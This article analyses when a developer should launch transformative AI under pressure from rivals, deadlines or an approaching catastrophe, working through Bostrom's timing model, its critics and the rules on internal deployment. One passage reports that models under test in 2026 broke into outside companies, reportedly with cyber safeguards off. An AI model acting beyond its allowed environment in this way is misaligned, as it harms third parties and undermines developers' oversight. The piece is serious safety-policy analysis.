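# Launching transformative AI under time pressure from rivals or from an approaching catastrophe

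## What counts as launching an unready AI system

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may have a working system, doubts about whether it is safe, and a reason to hurry. The developer can launch the system now or keep testing it. Makers of ordinary software often face this choice, and they usually recover from a bad launch because they can release a correction the following week. But a bad launch of one of the most powerful AI systems could do damage that no correction would undo. Delay may also harm people, if a less careful rival launches first or a disaster arrives that the system could have prevented.

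The choice matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution or greater. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a similar definition and a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of at least that size. It also qualifies if it can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, for roughly what human workers cost, or if it is itself the technology driving the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. A system could qualify and still be bad at many things people do well. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general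 intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and broader than "superintelligence", which greatly outperforms humans in almost every field.

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition of transformative AI misunderstand it. The bar is high, and a product that upends a single industry falls well short of it.

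### Launch comes in steps

A launch happens when an AI system can first act on the world outside its test environment, or when people outside that environment can first use it. Public release is the most visible kind of launch, but internal deployment, in which a company uses its own system for real work, often comes earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies developing them, and think some will probably never be deployed outside those companies.

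A developer that holds back public release for six months while its engineers use the system every day has already launched it internally. The users are a limited number of employees whom the company knows, but the system is working on live code and computers outside the test environment, often with more freedom than the public version will ever get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the differences between internal and public systems. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. And because a company can use its current system to build the next one, mistakes made inside can carry over into what it later sells.

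If a gap in a test environment lets an AI system act on the outside world, the test amounts to a launch that nobody decided on. This happened in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of these incidents, though he did not tie the remark to a specific case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

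The table shows what a system can typically reach at each stage and what the developer can take back afterwards. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Stage | What the system can reach | What the developer can take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and testing | The test environment, and whatever its builders failed to close off | Almost everything, by stopping the run and deleting the weights, unless someone has stolen a copy |
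| Internal deployment | The company's code, data and computers, sometimes including the training of the next model | Access, at once. Code that the system wrote, only if staff can trace it |
| Limited outside access | Chosen users and the systems they connect to it | Access, but nothing that users have already done or learned with it |
| Public release as a hosted service | Anyone with an account, hostile users included | Access, at a higher cost in money and reputation, and again none of the effects |
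| Publication of the weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, out of the developer's sight | Nothing |

In every row of the table except the last, a developer can nearly always withdraw access to the system, but undoing its effects gets harder further down the table. Switching a system off also helps only if someone notices the trouble before the system has copied itself elsewhere or done its damage. A staged release, which widens access step by step with a decision at each step, is attractive mainly because mistakes in the early steps are the easiest to recover from.

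It can be hard to identify when an internal system launches, because it may not change in clear steps. Kwon and Casper point out that without customers who need a stable version, a company can continuously retrain a system and connect it to new tools. A safety judgement made in March may then be weak evidence that the system staff are using in June is safe.

Lawmakers have not settled where in this sequence their rules should apply. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release. Yet Kwon and Casper read one proposed US federal act as enforceable only once a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. *Internal Deployment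 in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's law covers internal use, although Kwon and Casper think the law's wording on systems put into service for a company's "own use" suggests that it does.

### Unsafe, or not yet shown to be safe

A system is ready when the evidence shows that its launch risk, the probability that launching it at a given time ends in catastrophe, is acceptably low. An unready system may therefore be dangerous, or it may be safe but its developer doesn't yet have the evidence to know that. At launch, outsiders can't tell which is the case, and often the developer can't either.

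Haste makes developers more likely to launch a system that is dangerous or poorly understood. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of safety work. It can make a system less likely to cause catastrophic harm, and it can inform people about the system they have. A developer that cuts repairs short launches a more dangerous system, while one that cuts testing short understands its system less well and will sometimes launch a dangerous one that another round of tests would have caught.

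Part of Bostrom's model shows how large the second benefit can be. Suppose a system's true launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the system fails each independent safety test with exactly that probability. Before any test, the developer's best estimate of the risk is the average, 50 per cent. Bostrom's own model has safety work continuing between tests, but holding the system fixed isolates the effect of information. The estimate then falls to about 20 per cent after one pass and about 9 per cent after three in a row, even though the system is no safer. A system with a true risk of 80 per cent has one chance in five of passing a single test and less than one in a hundred of passing three, but a system with a true risk of 20 per cent passes all three about half the time. Bostrom says such tests are better at identifying the terrible cases than at distinguishing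 a ten per cent risk from a twenty per cent one.

"Launch risk" can mean either the actual danger the system poses or the developer's current estimate of that danger. Testing by itself changes only the estimate, and can raise it.

What counts as "acceptably low" is a value judgement that test results cannot settle, and it depends on the kind of launch. Evidence good enough to justify giving fifty vetted researchers access through a monitored service may be far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

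### The costs of waiting and what waiting buys

Any decision about timing also depends on the background hazard and safety progress. The background hazard is the yearly probability of the harm suffered while waiting, such as death or a catastrophe from another cause. Safety progress is the yearly rate at which further work reduces the launch risk. If the launch risk is 10 per cent and a year's work halves it, waiting that year lowers the risk by five percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if this reduction outweighs the hazards of that year. A formula for the best launch date makes the comparison exact, but even the rough version depends heavily on which harms people count.

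Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, so he includes all ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, in the background hazard. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live, or a constant hazard of about 2.5 per cent a year. Someone concerned only with the survival of humanity would leave out ordinary deaths and use a much smaller number. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they include different risks in the background hazard.

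The rate of safety progress also changes over time. Bostrom expects it to be moderate before the system exists and fastest in the first weeks or months afterward, when researchers can study the system itself. He expects it to slow over the following years as the easier problems run out. If he is right, the first month of extra testing improves safety far more than the twentieth. This pattern is an assumption of his model, and it depends on people using the time for safety work, since waiting alone produces no progress.

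The contrast between launch risk and background hazard follows an older distinction between step risks and state risks, which the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. A state risk comes from being in a condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could hit. State risks therefore give some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Whether a step risk gives a reason to hurry or to wait depends on whether the step is getting safer.

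Launch risk is the step risk here and the background hazard is the state risk, though the fit is imperfect. Bostrom grants that launch may be a series of advances and deployments rather than a single moment, but he treats it as one event to keep the model simple and expects the reasoning to carry over to messier cases. It probably does for the basic trade-off, but a model with a single irreversible step leaves out the option of stopping halfway, which is the reason to proceed in stages. The risk from a system that stays in use while its makers keep altering it also looks more like a continuing state risk than a one-time step risk.

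The size of the existing state risks is disputed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the dangers of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the danger of the transition itself. The guide also includes Kenzi Amodei's objection that we see no sign of alien civilisations around an enormous number of stars, so something must usually stop life from spreading that far. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably not runaway AI, since an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers, and so the dangers that come before AI deserve more weight. This argument is a weak basis for estimating the size of those dangers, because the obstacle may lie behind us, for instance at the origin of life. One reader also replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space.

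### Where the hurry comes from

A developer can feel the same urgency for different reasons. It may fear that a rival will launch first and take the first-mover advantage, meaning whatever a developer can gain only by launching before others. Or it may fear that the rival's system will be more dangerous than its own, a dilemma that some writers call the deployment problem. Even without a rival, a developer may feel pressure from an approaching catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war, if it believes its system could prevent the catastrophe or limit the damage. Urgency can also come from ordinary commercial deadlines, such as a promised product date, a contract or a funding round.

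One way to distinguish pressure from rivals, an approaching catastrophe and a commercial deadline is to ask who could remove it. Rivals can remove it by agreeing to wait, at least if each can check that the others are keeping the agreement. AI companies can't postpone a catastrophe such as an earthquake by agreeing to wait. A commercial deadline can usually be moved by the company or its customer, at the company's expense. In practice the categories blur, and a manager worried about a poor quarter may sincerely describe the problem as a race for the future of the world. If coming second would only lose the company some customers, the pressure is commercial, however fierce the competition.

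The pressures also affect different stages of deployment. A sales deadline pushes a developer towards public release, because that is where the revenue is. Rivalry can instead push it towards early internal deployment. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which a company uses its best system for AI research, pulls further ahead as a result, and has less reason to offer that system to outsiders. Such a company could be rushing even though it appears to the public to be holding back.

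### A three-month lead and six months of testing

A hypothetical laboratory has a finished system and a three-month lead over its nearest rival. Its safety team wants six more months of testing. The sales department has promised the product for the spring, and the chief executive says the laboratory cannot wait because the rival will get there first.

That does not follow from the numbers. The lead is the time until the rival has a comparable system, not the time until it launches one. If the rival finishes in month three and also tests for six months, it launches in month nine, three months after the laboratory. The laboratory loses first place only if the rival tests for less than three months. The chief executive's argument therefore depends on a guess about how cautious the rival will be, and the rival may well be making the same guess about the laboratory.

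Suppose next that the laboratory's own engineers have been using the system since it was finished, with permission to change live code. Then the laboratory has already launched it once, and the safety team is asking to delay only a wider release. The team should ask what evidence supported the internal use. The laboratory might also use the system to speed up its research during the six months and extend its lead, but that would increase the exposure that the testing was meant to limit.

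When the reason for haste is an approaching catastrophe, the risk of launching has to be weighed against the risk of waiting. Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent today and the team expects to reduce it to 4 per cent in six months. If the chance of a disaster that the system could prevent is 1 per cent a year, waiting adds about half a percentage point of risk and removes six. Someone who wanted to launch today would have to argue that the disaster is much nearer or that the team's forecast is too hopeful. The forecast deserves closer scrutiny, because the team may have chosen six months to run specific tests whose results could stop the launch, or only because it felt uneasy. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A laboratory that would launch in month six whatever the tests showed would gain little information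 it could use.

The sales promise is the easiest of these to deal with. The laboratory would lose money and perhaps a customer by breaking it, and it can weigh that loss against the risk to everyone else without knowing anything about its rival. If it still wants customers to have something by the spring, it could give a few of them monitored access while testing continues, provided the evidence so far supports doing so.

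## How to weigh launching now against waiting

A developer with no rival and no deadline need only weigh the background hazard against safety progress. It can use a short calculation to find when waiting stops being worthwhile. Most disagreement about launch timing is about the inputs to that calculation.

### A rule for one developer

Suppose safety work lowers the launch risk at a steady rate r, so that after t years it has fallen from its starting value p0 to

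p(t) = p0·e^(−rt)

If the background hazard h is constant, the chance of getting through those t years unharmed is e^(−ht). Suppose also that a successful launch ends the background hazard. The chance of a good outcome is then

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Each extra moment of waiting lowers the chance of getting as far as the launch, at the proportional rate h. It also raises the chance that the launch goes well, at the proportional rate rp/(1 − p). That gain shrinks as p falls, and it exactly offsets the loss when

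p = h/(h + r)

The developer should keep working until the launch risk is at or below this level, then launch. If the starting risk is above this level, the wait is (1/r) × ln(p0(h + r)/h) years.

The table shows results for a system with a launch risk of 10 per cent and safety progress of 20 per cent a year. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. The hazard of 0.1 per cent is a guess at the yearly risk of human extinction from causes other than AI, and the hazard of 2.5 per cent is ordinary mortality, one death a year for every 40 people.

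| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of a good outcome, h = 0.1% | Chance of a good outcome, h = 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 95.8% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 97.7% | 76.8% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 97.8% | 60.5% |

At the lower hazard, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.5 per cent, which takes 15 years. At the higher hazard, the cut-off is about 11 per cent, and the system's risk is already below that, so the developer should launch at once. The two cases have the same system and safety team, and differ only in what counts as harm from waiting. The 0.1 per cent column gives humanity's chance of surviving to a good outcome, and the 2.5 per cent column gives a typical living person's chance of being there to see it.

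Both answers are less definite than they look. At the lower hazard, waiting ten years achieves nearly as much as waiting fifteen. At the higher hazard, a starting risk of 12 per cent instead of 10 would change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting nearly five months.

The same rule appears in Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites among earlier work on timing. The model balances the background risk that accumulates during a delay against the one-off risk of launching. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the proportional gain in safety equals the background hazard. If the hazard h is constant and the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r, that happens when the launch risk reaches h/(h + r). Actors who estimate the hazard differently would therefore choose different launch dates. In the worked case, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent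 a year would wait less than four years and launch at a risk of nearly 5 per cent. A catastrophe with a known date, or a rival, would need a different calculation because the hazard would no longer be constant.

### Two standards of value

The choice between the two hazards reflects an ethical disagreement about whose interests count. A person-affecting standard counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal standard also counts people who might live in the future. Ordinary deaths are still bad on the impersonal standard, but extinction is a far greater loss because it would prevent every later generation from existing. The relevant hazard on that standard is therefore close to the risk of extinction alone.

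Even by the impersonal standard, delay is not always better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise. A long delay would leave more time for dangers from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology to arise. A war, or a build-up of computing hardware that makes later progress more abrupt, could also make the launch itself riskier.

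A large AI risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it. If the launch risk is 30 per cent and no amount of work will reduce it, a developer gains nothing by waiting, unless it is willing never to launch.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom works out the person-affecting case at length. He is responding to writers who compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. He replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal, and a successful operation brings many more years in better health. Postponing the operation can still make sense if a safer method is on the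 way.

His simplest model leaves out timing and compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence under human control would produce medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

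(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, it would fall to 33 per cent.

Few people would face a choice between launching immediately and never launching, so Bostrom next lets the developer pick a date. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to (h − m)/(h + r), where m is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. This differs slightly from the rule derived above because Bostrom also gives some value to the years people live before the launch. The table shows the delays that maximise life expectancy in his model.

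| Yearly cut in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
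| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. That looks like a slip, since his formula gives the larger number.)

Long delays appear only in the middle rows, where safety work progresses at a moderate rate. When progress is very slow, an early launch is best because people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. When progress is very fast, the developer can launch early because the safety work is soon finished. The risk at launch differs greatly between these two cases. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the developer launches with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. With progress of 99 per cent a year, it waits twelve months and launches with a risk of about half a per cent.

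The system can still be dangerous at the launch times in the table. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the model's optimal launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of universal death is still 19 per cent. This is optimal because, by then, existing people would lose more from another year of ordinary mortality than they would gain from another year of safety work.

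### Impatience, better lives and caution

People often care less about benefits the further off they are. Most of the years in a centuries-long life are far off, so discounting future years makes the gamble much less attractive. Under Bostrom's formula, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Discounting at that rate would also lead a developer facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year to wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

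The prospect of better lives after the launch favours launching sooner. If a year of life then were twice as good as a year now, the 44 per cent threshold would rise to 72 per cent, and the 29-year wait would disappear again. But at a 3 per cent discount rate and with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch is never best at a risk above about 34 per cent, however good life afterwards would be. Waiting means that some people may die before the launch, but it improves the odds that people will get those better lives at all.

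Some readers who discussed the paper online complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that a million years would have produced "launch immediately" nearly everywhere. A million years would have that effect if the only choice were between launching now and never launching. In the timing model, however, a million-year life would raise the acceptable risk at 10 per cent progress only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent.

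Bostrom also accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, which suggests that extra years are worth less to them the more they already have. He models this with a standard curve from economics and takes its steepness from studies of how people value length of life. This change favours somewhat more caution. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, immediate launch was best once he had included discounting and better lives, but now it is best to wait 1.1 years.

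The curve is mild, however. Someone with the degree of caution he assumes would refuse the coin toss for a doubled life but accept it for a life a little over two and a half times as long. A person with 40 years left would therefore accept an even chance of dying now or living about 102 more years. I expect many people would refuse, but the studies behind the curve did not cover lives of several centuries, and nobody knows how far it can be extrapolated.

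In a 2024 model by Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If growth only makes rich people richer, the planner should not risk much for it, but if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept far more total risk. Jones argued in 2016 that safety is like a luxury good, so a society may want to slow its growth as it gets richer.

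### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far has a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom's longer model includes the early burst of progress he expects once the system exists. In that model, safety work reduces the remaining risk at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the following year, 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent indefinitely after that. It removes nearly half the launch risk in the first 16 months and, at the 5 per cent rate, less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years.

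The best policy is usually a short pause after the system is finished. For a system five years away, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year until then, Bostrom's model recommends a pause of 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. Both lengths recur throughout his results because he assumed that progress would slow down at those points, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The lesson that a pause should last as long as the fast progress lasts still seems sound.

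Bostrom then considers a developer who can shorten the time until the system exists, and finds that in many cases the developer should. Suppose the system is ten years away by default, the risk is 50 per cent and early safety work removes 5 per cent a year. The best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the developer should build the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

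The advice to hurry needs more support than the advice to pause. In the model, the burst of progress is the same size however quickly the developer reaches it. But researchers who had spent ten years developing tests and theories would probably get more out of the finished system than researchers who had spent one. If so, skipping that preparation also makes the pause meant to compensate for it less useful. A developer that hurries because it plans to pause later must also be able to carry out the pause, which competition may prevent.

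A developer can time its launch better by using safety test results than by fixing the date in advance. When Bostrom adds such tests to his model, the developer launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Expected value rises in both because the developer waits longer for the systems that need it.

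The background hazard can also change. Bostrom thinks that any sudden change around the arrival of very capable AI is more likely to be for the worse, through new weapons or a major war, which favours a shorter pause. Effective anti-ageing medicine would favour a longer one. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they could expect no more deaths during fifty years of extra safety work than during ten years at present.

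### Who would want to go first

Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. Someone who is 85 or terminally ill may have no chance of benefiting from a launch ten years away, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. People with poor lives also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch if they think only of themselves.

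Many policymakers and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Combined with those differences, this view favours an earlier date than a plain average does. But the conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If people are worse off the fewer years they have already lived, the extra weight goes to the young, who do better with a later launch. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong measure and finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries that comparison favours an earlier launch, because the young can expect longer total lives than most of their elders. For poor countries, where many children die in infancy, he leaves the answer open. A later launch would also be better if a life were complete at about seventy and later years added little. Bostrom rejects that view too, partly because old age now brings illness and loneliness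 that the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Concern for relatives does not clearly change the result. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel.

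### How a pause can do harm

In all these models, a decision-maker can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that in practice, trying to delay can leave the world worse off than not trying. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. A national ban may push the work to less careful countries, and one with an exemption for national security may push it into the military. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, later progress may be more sudden and leave less time to react. A strict global ban might never end, and it would need a strong enforcement body, which would bring its own dangers.

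The danger differs with the kind of pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer spends part of its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last too long, and an international one longer still, although he sees some promise in a short, agreed suspension of large training runs, verified by inspectors. He lists possible dangers without estimating how likely each is. Most of them concern governments and movements, and give a single developer little reason against testing its finished system for another six months.

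A single developer could also postpone the launch endlessly. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps balking at getting into cold water. Decision-makers who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to leave the launch to their successors, who will feel the same. Contrary to one reader's suspicion, rerunning the model each year for the people then alive would not lead to endless waiting. The rule sets a level of launch risk rather than a length of time, and each year of successful safety work brings the system closer to that level.

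### The people left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile on the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk. For a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the simple rule gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch risk below 1 per cent, compared with 9.4 years and 19 per cent under the person-affecting model.

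Bostrom states the restriction openly and says he left the impersonal analysis for future work that may never get done. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others act on them. Replying to similar complaints from readers, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and worth studying separately. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage.

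The reader has the stronger argument, because a little concern for the future changes the result a great deal. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case just described, that sacrifice would allow about ten more years of waiting, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. So someone with a mostly person-affecting view could still reject Bostrom's date.

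### Consent and the division of the benefits

Unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for himself, a developer that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, and Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would give it, because he thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Even if Bostrom's calculation of their life expectancy is correct, that would not give anyone the authority to take the risk on their behalf.

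The models also treat a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, saying that the launch risk can stand for the expected share of people killed. One reader found this damning because hardly anyone would approve of killing a fifth of the population so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that he never meant the 97 per cent threshold to show what risk is acceptable. His reply explains why the certain killing seems worse, but anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to find the gamble worse, because the four-fifths who survived the killing could rebuild.

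Every version of the model assumes that all survivors get the long life. If only one person in ten received it and the others kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the 97 per cent threshold would fall to 77 per cent. If one in a hundred received it, the threshold would be about 25 per cent. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most. He also treats death as the worst result, but several readers thought permanent subjection to whoever controlled the system was more likely. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the threshold would be just under 49 per cent. He notes, however, that a system with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of such a system tolerable.

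Other readers asked why longer lives have to come from superintelligence. Ordinary medical research might extend life, or people might preserve their brains in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a later launch. But he thought preservation faced formidable social obstacles and progress on ageing had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed up ageing research. His paper shows how a fall in mortality would change the timing, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so its main tables don't account for one.

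### The missing number

People who disagree about values can still agree on the launch date if safety progress is fast enough, but nobody knows how fast it is. In the first worked case, with a starting risk of 10 per cent and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the developer should launch at once if the rate of safety progress, r, is 0.5 per cent a year. It should wait 37 years if r is 2 per cent, 15 years if r is 20 per cent, and less than three years if r is 200 per cent. At the higher hazard of 2.5 per cent, waiting becomes better than launching at once when r passes 22.5 per cent, which is barely above the figure in the example.

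The developer also has some control over r, since it decides how many researchers and computers to assign to safety. Slow progress may be due to a hard problem or a small budget, and only the first is a reason to stop waiting. Measuring r would require at least two good estimates of the launch risk, made some months apart. The pass-or-fail tests in Bostrom's model are too coarse for this, since a developer would have to detect a fall in risk from, say, 20 per cent to 10 per cent to know whether waiting was helping.

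## Imminent catastrophe as a reason to launch early

The rule for timing a launch assumes that the background hazard stays the same from year to year. But a developer may believe that most of the danger lies in the next few months, because a pandemic has begun or a war looks likely by the autumn. If its unready system could prevent the disaster, the developer has an argument for launching at once:

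1. An unrecoverable catastrophe is near.
2. The system could avert it.
3. Nothing safer could.
4. Launching the system now is less dangerous than the catastrophe.
5. Waiting would forfeit the chance to avert it.

To test the fourth premise, a developer should compare the extra risk it takes on by launching early with how much of the danger from the catastrophe an early launch removes. Comparing the whole launch risk with the chance of the catastrophe is right only if the system is certain to work and the developer would otherwise never launch. A developer that plans to launch next year anyway will run a launch risk even if it waits.

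### A worked example

Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent now and another year of work would reduce it to 10 per cent. Let c be the chance that an unrecoverable catastrophe strikes within the year, and a the chance that the system averts it if the launch goes well. Launching now leads to a good outcome with probability

0.8 × (1 − c(1 − a))

and waiting a year leads to one with probability

0.9 × (1 − c)

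Launching now is therefore better when

c > 0.1 / (0.9 − 0.8(1 − a))

| Chance that the system averts the catastrophe | Launch now if the catastrophe is likelier than |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 11% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 56% |

The developer should launch now if the catastrophe is 15 per cent likely and the system is certain to avert it, even though the risk from launching is higher than 15 per cent. If the catastrophe is 30 per cent likely but the system has only a one in four chance of averting it, the developer should wait, even though the catastrophe is more likely than a disaster caused by launching.

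The chance of averting the catastrophe depends not only on the system's intelligence but also on whether it works fast enough and whether people act on what it produces. If an AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to manufacture and administer it. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, to counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war. But a developer that has cut testing short knows less about both what its system can do and whether it is safe, so it has little basis for assuming the top row of the table.

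### How near the catastrophe has to be

Even the lowest threshold in the table is more than a hundred times the earlier guess of 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. A developer therefore needs specific evidence that this year is unlike other years, such as an asteroid with a known orbit or a lethal virus that is already spreading. A general sense that the world has become more dangerous is not enough, and alarm can distort the developer's estimate of the risk.

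Bostrom thought in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a ten-year delay would add very little risk if the world's technology didn't change. He now writes that the risk seems likely to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. A gradual increase would justify launching somewhat earlier under the ordinary timing rule, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe imminent.

Binder's timing model, set out in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, implies that publishing a safety technique could raise the total risk, because governments that fear for their own survival accept a higher launch risk than is best for humanity. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, humanity does best to wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 per cent, but a government facing a 1 per cent yearly chance of destruction would accept about 9 per cent. A technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 per cent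 would make that government willing to launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

Publishing the technique does harm only if something would have stopped the government from launching later without it, or if a more patient developer would have launched first. Otherwise, if ordinary safety work would have brought the risk down to 9 per cent within a few years, the government would have launched then, at a higher risk than 5 per cent.

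### Safer measures and later chances

Quarantines, stockpiles, evacuation and diplomacy can reduce the danger without a launch. If such measures halve the chance of the catastrophe whatever the developer does, the original chance must be twice as high to justify launching now. The threshold rises from 11 to 22 per cent for a system that is certain to work, and from 20 to 40 per cent for one that has an even chance of working.

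The developer may also be able to keep the finished system on standby and launch it if the danger becomes clearer. Suppose the system would certainly avert the catastrophe, and a warning would come early enough to use it half the time. Even if an emergency launch carried the full 20 per cent risk, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify launching now would rise from 11 to 20 per cent. Standby is worth much less against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone notices.

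The developer also does not have to commit to waiting a full year. If the launch risk falls by a constant percentage each month, from 20 to 10 per cent over the year, a month of work reduces it to about 18.9 per cent. Launching a perfectly effective system today is then better than launching it next month only if the chance of catastrophe during that month exceeds about 1.4 per cent. The developer can repeat the comparison every month using what it has learned.

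### Catastrophes that people survive

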